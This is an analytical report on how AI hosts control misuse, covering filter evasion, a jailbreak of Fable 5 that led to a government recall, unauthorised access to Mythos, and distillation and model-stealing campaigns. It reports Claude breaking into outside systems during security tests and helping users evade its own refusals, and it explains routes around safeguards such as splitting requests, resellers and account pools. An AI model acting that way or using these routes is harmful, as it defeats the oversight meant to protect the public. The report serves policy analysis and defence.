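The filters did little or nothing to hinder the other three projects, which were on a family of viruses and on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts from studying new compounds, which might become painkillers or poisons.

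Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably detect a scientist's intentions from a technical question. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which check the person and their institution as well as the request. DNA synthesis companies likewise already screen both the customer and the sequence.

There is good reason to check institutions, because context made the first case worrying. A broader filter would also block a lot of honest work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But a programme that checked only names and employers might have admitted the researchers in the first case, because their application presented them as civilians.

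### What a host can do about misuse

Hosting makes six kinds of control possible, and Anthropic used all of them. Logs, the stored records of requests and answers, let investigators connect events that look harmless on their own. For example, investigators started from one account and traced about 70 apparently independent news sites to a French advertising agency. They can also use logs to find propaganda while people are still writing it, whereas a social network can normally find it only after publication.

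A provider that keeps logs can still miss harmful use when it searches them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real outside systems during three of the company's own security tests. Anthropic found these incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August (Anthropic, 2026). No customer was to blame for these incidents and nobody was trying to hide them, so a search for people who disguise their requests will probably miss more.

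Filters can stop misuse before it causes harm, and so can training the model to refuse harmful requests. Google lists both among its protections for Gemini, along with disabling malicious accounts. Both are less reliable when a user splits harmful work into small pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but it was less consistent when he spread the work across smaller sessions.

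Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. Anthropic can require a check when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country Anthropic does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks will not stop everyone. One criminal group in the September report had automated the process of getting past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

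A ban immediately ends access through an account, but it hurts an honest-looking customer far more than a user with many spare accounts. Bans help most when the provider can link accounts to each other, as in one Iranian surveillance case where it identified and banned 16 accounts together.

Companies can see more misuse when they share warnings. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its service after a ban. That tip led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that was using Claude to write posts in batches of 50.

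The last control is the provider's ability to update its service. After several weapons cases, Anthropic added filters for work on explosives and weapons, and the filters apply to customers without anyone having to install them. Someone building a weapon with an open-weight model could leave such filters out.

### How users get around the host

Proxy resellers weaken nearly every control, because the host sees the reseller and not the customer. One reseller passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. One of those customers used Claude to write an entire virus research proposal in about an hour. A reseller's account looks to the host like a single user with strangely varied interests, and an identity check identifies only the reseller.

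Some users also divide their work between AI companies. The dating studio had Claude write the conversations, while other developers' models suggested replies to its human workers and made pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Each company sees only part of the activity, and unless they share what they find, none of them may see enough to act.

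The host also cannot review past use by customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because it does not keep their requests and answers. The virology platform normally sent its traffic through a zero-retention service, but investigators found its developers also using Claude outside that service, through ordinary accounts and resellers. After the bans, the platform's scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

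A user may also finish the harmful product before the host acts. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped Claude from helping with further design work, but it did not shut down the finished system, which uses AI models that run on its own computers.

AI is sometimes only a small part of the operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake, Russian-controlled research centre in Latin America. Its local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of its published research themselves. Closing the ChatGPT accounts made the centre's work harder but left its staff in place.

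### How much harm the controls prevented

These reports are convincing evidence that a host can discover misuse that outsiders would probably miss, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the host prevents. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. It does not estimate how much misuse it failed to detect, so we cannot even roughly estimate *b*, the share of harmful use that the provider blocks.

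Anthropic also investigated itself. It has a commercial interest in looking vigilant, and its argument for trusted-user programmes also supports keeping models under its own control. But the report contains several unflattering admissions, such as that Claude helped evade its own refusals. Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. For instance, the research project All Eyes On Wagner independently identified the people behind a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and its tip started Anthropic's investigation.

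Outsiders cannot check the rest without the logs, and the company decides who sees them. After the security-test incidents, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for the relevant logs. Anthropic answered, and Casar complained in his reply that the company had failed to release them (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). There are good reasons not to publish customers' logs, but an auditor could examine a random sample in confidence and estimate how much the company had missed.

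The propaganda cases come closest to showing that Anthropic prevented harm, since it closed several operations before they had an audience. But the benefit is uncertain even there, because most such propaganda attracts little attention anyway, and the operations with the widest reach had state broadcasters to distribute their material. In the hacking cases, Anthropic often acted after the theft. It may have prevented later thefts, but we don't know how many the hackers would have attempted, or whether they carried on with another model.

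The missing evidence is a comparison of the damage done by similar criminals, some using hosted models and others using open-weight ones. Provider logs can't provide this, because someone who runs a downloaded model sends no requests to its developer, but evidence from victims might. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found a criminal with an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. GTIG believes the criminal developed the attack with AI, and its discovery may have prevented mass use. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. Researchers could begin to make the comparison if investigators of ordinary break-ins routinely recorded which model the attackers had used.

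### The absence of Fable and Mythos

All but one of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's less capable models. The exception, a distillation case, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos class. The general public cannot use Mythos, and Fable has stricter filters than the older models. We would expect this pattern if strict control works.

We might see the same thing even if it did not work very well. Few people have access to Mythos, so few could misuse it. Anthropic launched Fable during 2026, which gave criminals less time to use it and investigators less time to find them. A comparison would have to divide the number of cases by the amount of use, and Anthropic does not give those figures. Anthropic might also have missed some misuse of Fable, especially by the most skilled users.

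Fable's filters may also have moved the harm elsewhere. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. The filters protected Fable, but they reduced total harm only to the extent that the other models were less useful to Zhipu.

### The cost to privacy

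A host has to examine the conversations of many harmless users to find a few harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 10 million users, one in 10,000 of them dangerous, and that an automatic detector flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about 92% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. The host could ban everyone flagged, including the innocent, or have employees check each case first, which would mean reading thousands of innocent people's conversations.

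Some of those people never chose to deal with the host. Users of the dating apps believed they were confiding in a possible partner, and the exchanges Anthropic sampled included disclosures of illness and acute distress. Commercial customers may worry more about trade secrets. United Shoe used what it learned from its machines against its competitors, and an AI host can learn far more. Thieves can also steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them.

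Anthropic answers that some record-keeping is necessary to offer advanced biological abilities safely. It points out that scientists inadvertently reveal information that helps others defend against biological threats. In its published cases, it withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. Withholding these details protects the scientists from the public, but not from Anthropic or the governments it shares its findings with.

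A filter can check a request without storing it, so a host can offer zero retention and still block plainly dangerous questions. But the host can then no longer notice a project that takes shape over several weeks, as the bird flu research did. The cases therefore support keeping records for the most dangerous abilities and for customers who want to use them. They are a much weaker argument for keeping every customer's conversations, and they do not establish how long a host needs to keep any of them.

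## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: restricting, losing and withdrawing access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to offer it to the public. A few outsiders reportedly gained access to it the same day. In June Anthropic launched two successors. Three days later, a US government order led it to switch both off for everyone, which it could do within hours because it hosted the models.

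### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Criminals can use such flaws until software makers learn of them and repair them. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar abilities before long and wanted to give defenders a head start.

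Project Glasswing therefore gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use for them. Anthropic did not yet have filters it trusted to block the model's most dangerous answers, so safety depended mainly on who could use it. Approved organisations could also use the model through a cloud company, and Amazon's cloud division offered it from the first day, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced.

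How much this restriction could achieve depended on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) looks separately at two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks.

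The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, software that experts and AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

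Keeping the model from criminals thus probably delayed their progress in writing exploits by several months, but perhaps barely slowed their progress in finding flaws. The delay is still useful because an attack needs both a flaw and an exploit. The benefit shrinks as other models catch up, so it depends on how many flaws defenders repair in the meantime.

### Outsiders on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group found the model by combining this person's credentials with details from a data breach at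 Mercor, an AI training startup.

The group reportedly used the model often, but not for hacking. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) gives curiosity as the motive, while SiliconANGLE reports that the group avoided hacking tasks to avoid attracting attention. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence of access. The evidence of how the group used the model is weaker because it comes largely from one unnamed person, who also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

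Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It said it had no sign of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the contractor.

Nobody reported that the group took the model's weights. It could only use the model, so Anthropic or the contractor could end its access by cancelling the credentials. The access keys that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole could be cancelled in the same way.

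But someone has to notice an intruder before cutting them off, and people who do harmless things with a contractor's credentials are hard to tell from the contractor. Two weeks passed between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on 23 April in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access, and late that month VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed revoking it.

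David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 organisations each let 60 people use the model, and that each of these 3,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the chance per person is one in 10,000, the overall chance is still about 26%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but the only evidence he offered was the forum's success.

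### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said at the launch that both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without the safeguards against hacking.

Fable 5 has filters, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a filter flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. In early use, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to the two models for 30 days, including requests that arrived through cloud partners, to detect attacks spread over many requests. Businesses that wanted zero retention had to use other models.

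Outsiders competing for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours testing the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. However, the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic said it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks completely.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter (News Times, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls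 unprecedented.

The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A host can see every request without knowing its users' nationality. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was switching both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

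The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon alerted the government, according to Rep. Liccardo's office.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Unnamed sources said another motive was fear that a group linked to China might gain Mythos's abilities by the same route. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the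 model’s return* treats that explanation as unconfirmed.

### Whether the order was proportionate

Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that one narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product offered to hundreds of millions of people, and that no leading developer could release a new model under that standard. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts.

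The company then tried the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model the company asked to write the demonstration could do so, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to prevent the behaviour that Amazon had found. A complete shutdown raises *b*, the share of harmful use blocked, to 1 for that model. But *s*, the share of blocked users who can do the same harm elsewhere, was also close to 1, so *b*(1 − *s*) was close to zero.

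The tests do not settle the question, partly because Anthropic was arguing its own case. Officials may also have been more worried about what a better jailbreak would make possible than about the flaws in the report. Mythos 5 was well ahead of other models at writing exploits, so someone who unlocked all its abilities would have had no equal substitute, and *s* would have been much lower. This is the best argument for the order, but its strength depends on how likely such a jailbreak was, and the letter contained nothing about that.

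A narrower recall was technically possible. Anthropic already sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8, and it could have sent every request to look for software flaws there too until it had a better filter. But this would not have satisfied the order, which restricted who could use the models rather than what they could ask.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, House members had already questioned the new use of export controls.

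### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. According to Bove, these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, first on its own services, with the cloud platforms to follow.

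Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter against Amazon's method, and says it blocks the method in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is a poor guide to how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, their judgment weakens the case for the shutdown, although they may not have reached it until after the order.

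The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. It had already designed Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past these filters only unlocks more of those requests, but the margin also means that honest programmers get worse answers.

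Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It began working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale covers how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure.

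Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement after the dispute. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 for general use and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In October it opened a larger programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

### Who controlled the models

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, designed the filters and could switch the models off, so it held most of what Grossman and Hart call residual rights. But in practice, others controlled part of the access. The security of Mythos Preview also depended on a contractor's systems, and outsiders gained access through the contractor.

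Amazon sold access to the models through its cloud, used Mythos to check its own software, and found the jailbreak that led to the shutdown. A cloud partner with skilled researchers is a useful check on a developer that would prefer to keep selling. But the partner may also compete with the developer, so a government that receives a jailbreak report from one needs to test the claim itself.

The government gained control by threatening Anthropic, which held the weights and ran the servers. One letter was enough because nobody else could supply the models. When the government eased the restrictions on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", so for the next four days he had the final say over who could use Mythos 5. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026)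 in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Such power can protect the public when a company plays down a danger, but it can also serve other ends. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no public evidence that this dispute caused the June order. But when an order comes in a secret letter with no stated reason, customers cannot easily tell whether it is a safety measure or a political one.

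The government's legal authority was also uncertain. Under US export law, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a hosted model counts as a release, because the user receives answers but never sees the weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that distillation turns access into a transfer of the technology. But the rules on releases to foreigners exempt software in the form that computers run, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

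According to the essay, giving a foreigner the weights themselves would probably count as a release. Officials may therefore have clearer authority over weights than over a hosted model. But they can do little once copies of the weights are abroad, while they can end access to a hosted model worldwide in an evening.

### What a recall costs

A recall this fast gives customers no time to prepare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find every program that sent requests to the two models and disable or redirect it. Some businesses had set their software to adopt the newest model automatically, so they could lose a service they had never deliberately chosen. Opus 4.8 was available as a replacement, but the law firm warned that a company might have to review its contracts and data rules before switching.

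Foreign users had the most reason to worry, because the order was aimed at them. American organisations on the approved list could get Mythos 5 back from 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June. The order was meant to prevent hacking, but it also took the model away from people who were using it to stop hackers, and Axios reports that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Like Iran waiting for Russian reactor fuel, a foreign company that relies on a hosted American model has to consider what it would do if the supply stopped.

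If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order three days later could not have recalled the copies, and their owners could have run them without the new filter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so anyone who ran the published weights without the filters would have had something close to Mythos 5.

A recall, like an account ban, prevents only further use. Someone who used Fable 5 to find a software flaw between 9 and 12 June still knew about the flaw on 13 June. A recall is therefore most useful when the provider or the government acts before many people have learned how to misuse the model.

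The June shutdown also gave honest customers, especially foreign ones, a stronger reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. If recalls become common, more customers will probably do so, and the next recall will then affect fewer users.

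## The distillation campaigns against hosted models

A host cannot take back the answers its customers have received, and a distiller can use those answers to train another model. Even perfect security around the weights would not prevent this.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accepts this as legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but objects to competitors copying its models through accounts opened under false names.

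### From prompts to a trained student

The distiller first collects prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, in the areas where it wants its own model, the student, to improve. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, then removes refusals, duplicates and mistakes. A program can do much of this filtering by running the teacher's code or comparing a result with the known solution. Finally, the distiller trains the student on what is left.

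Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Take a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum runs over every token in every saved answer. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 80%, it adds only 0.22. The student thus becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

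A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the token the model chose, whereas a company that distils its own model can also train the student model on the probabilities the original gave to all the other tokens.

Written reasoning is much more useful to a distiller than a bare answer. A bare answer of 204 gives the student model one or two tokens to learn from, and the student may learn only to guess plausible numbers. The reasoning may contain thousands of tokens that show how the teacher model divided up the problem and where it identified a mistake. Each step is also easier to predict from the previous one than the answer is from the question. A student that has learned to write such steps can use them on new problems.

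The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A score takes very few tokens, so the amount of text a distiller collects is an imperfect guide to how much it gains. Anthropic found DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using Claude to score attempts in this way.

### Recovering the weights themselves

Earlier researchers tried to work out a hosted model's actual weights from its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, succeeded with simple models. One type, logistic regression, multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the conversion:

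log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

Each query gives one equation, and there are *n* + 1 unknowns, so *n* + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. With 20 inputs, that takes 21 queries. On Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, the researchers needed between 650 and about 4,000 queries to copy logistic regressions and decision trees almost exactly.

A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, and nobody knows how to solve for all of them in this way. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer. That layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. Someone who collects enough scores can find *h* and then the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates.

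The researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on interface features that revealed token probabilities and let customers adjust them. OpenAI and Google changed those features afterwards.

Hiding a few numbers blocked that attack without spoiling the product for most customers. Distillation is harder to block because it needs only the text that customers pay for. It also produces something different, a student model with its own weights, which can differ from the teacher in size and design. The student may reproduce some of the teacher's abilities well and others badly.

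### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic identified the companies partly from technical data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

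Other American developers reported similar activity that month. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing the Chinese technology group Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between April and June.

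By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and it gave counts for five of them. The table's last column divides each count by the number of days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
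| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ too much for the totals to give a fair ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high, perhaps because Anthropic measured it during a busy fortnight. Adding the 151 million exchanges to the 29 million in the June letter would count some exchanges twice.

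Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. It also used Claude for its own AI research, for example to help build the software in which it trains models.

On 30 September OpenAI said that since July it had been disrupting a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. These figures are far smaller than Anthropic's, but they seem to cover only attempts to extract the hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the campaign to Moonshot.

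### Copying through resellers

Most of the distillers reached Claude through proxy resellers, which also hide other kinds of misuse. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

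Spreading the work over so many accounts defeats the usage limits that Shevlane suggested. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each, which a limit might catch. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests came from more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 per account per day, fewer than many office workers send to a chatbot.

Some of the companies barely needed to write prompts because they used their customers' requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of programming tools. Because real users wrote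 these requests, they lacked the repetition that normally reveals distillation.

Relaying also exposed those people's data to a company they had not chosen. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, who thought they were using Kimi, revealed internal code and working login details from several major companies. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations to Claude, passing on the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people.

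A distiller can also avoid contact with the host. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' exchanges. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to harvest the conversations. In such cases, the users may be honest customers who don't know that the answers will train a competitor's model.

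### How much text this could be

Anthropic did not report how long the exchanges were. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would contain 151 billion tokens. An average of 300 tokens would give 45 billion, and 3,000 would give 453 billion.

Any of these amounts is very large for distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its own R1 model into smaller ones in early 2025, and Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 190 times as many exchanges. But 151 billion tokens is about 0.4% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba says it first trained Qwen3, an earlier model. Text from Claude could therefore have dominated the later stages of training, which train a model to reason and use tools, while making up a tiny part of its total training data.

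The count is evidence of a great effort by Alibaba, but it does not measure what Alibaba gained. Some of the exchanges were ordinary research help, and filtering would have removed others. Published experiments also show that the number of examples does not directly determine a model's ability.

### How much ability the student gains

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) distilled a hosted Google model that displayed its reasoning. They collected 59,000 examples, selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and trained a mid-sized Qwen model on them in 26 minutes using 16 specialised chips. The Qwen model solved 8 of 30 problems in a mathematics competition before this training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers extended its reasoning.

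Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 16, hardly better than training on the 1,000 selected ones. Training on 1,000 random examples gave only 11. Good selection can matter more than volume, so a host that cuts a campaign from millions of exchanges to thousands may not have prevented much of the transfer.

DeepSeek's R1 paper compares distillation with the main alternative, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes. A Qwen model of the same size as the one in the s1 study scored 47.0% on the same competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after distillation from R1. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a more elaborate form of distillation, in which a small student model writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The method raised the student's score from 55.0% to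 74.4%, using about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. Hosts do not normally reveal all of these probabilities, but Microsoft researchers have since developed a related method that needs only the teacher's text.

These are large gains, but the student models started far behind their teachers. A developer whose model is nearly as good as Claude has less to learn from it. Most of the results come from mathematics, where a distiller can easily check the answers. Reasoning also seems to transfer better than facts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT's answers and found that they picked up its confident style but little of its factual knowledge.

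Developers can also train strong reasoning models without copying another company's model. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without any distillation from outside models, and it scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of the competition. But Microsoft can afford far more computing than most developers, so this does not show that the Chinese companies could have done the same as quickly or cheaply.

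Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The first claim fits the published experiments. The second is plausible, because general reasoning helps with almost any technical problem, but Anthropic gave no figures that would let anyone check it.

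### Whether the safeguards come too

The filters, monitoring and account rules around Claude are separate from the model, so a student model trained on Claude's answers cannot learn them. Refusals are the only safeguard it could learn, because a refusal is a kind of answer.

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. A distilled model was less safe than the safety-trained model it was built from. But R1 had weak safeguards itself, so we can't infer from this result what a student model would learn from a more cautious teacher. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had R1 write 15,000 examples of reasoning that led to a refusal where one was appropriate. Student models trained on these examples became safer and still reasoned well.

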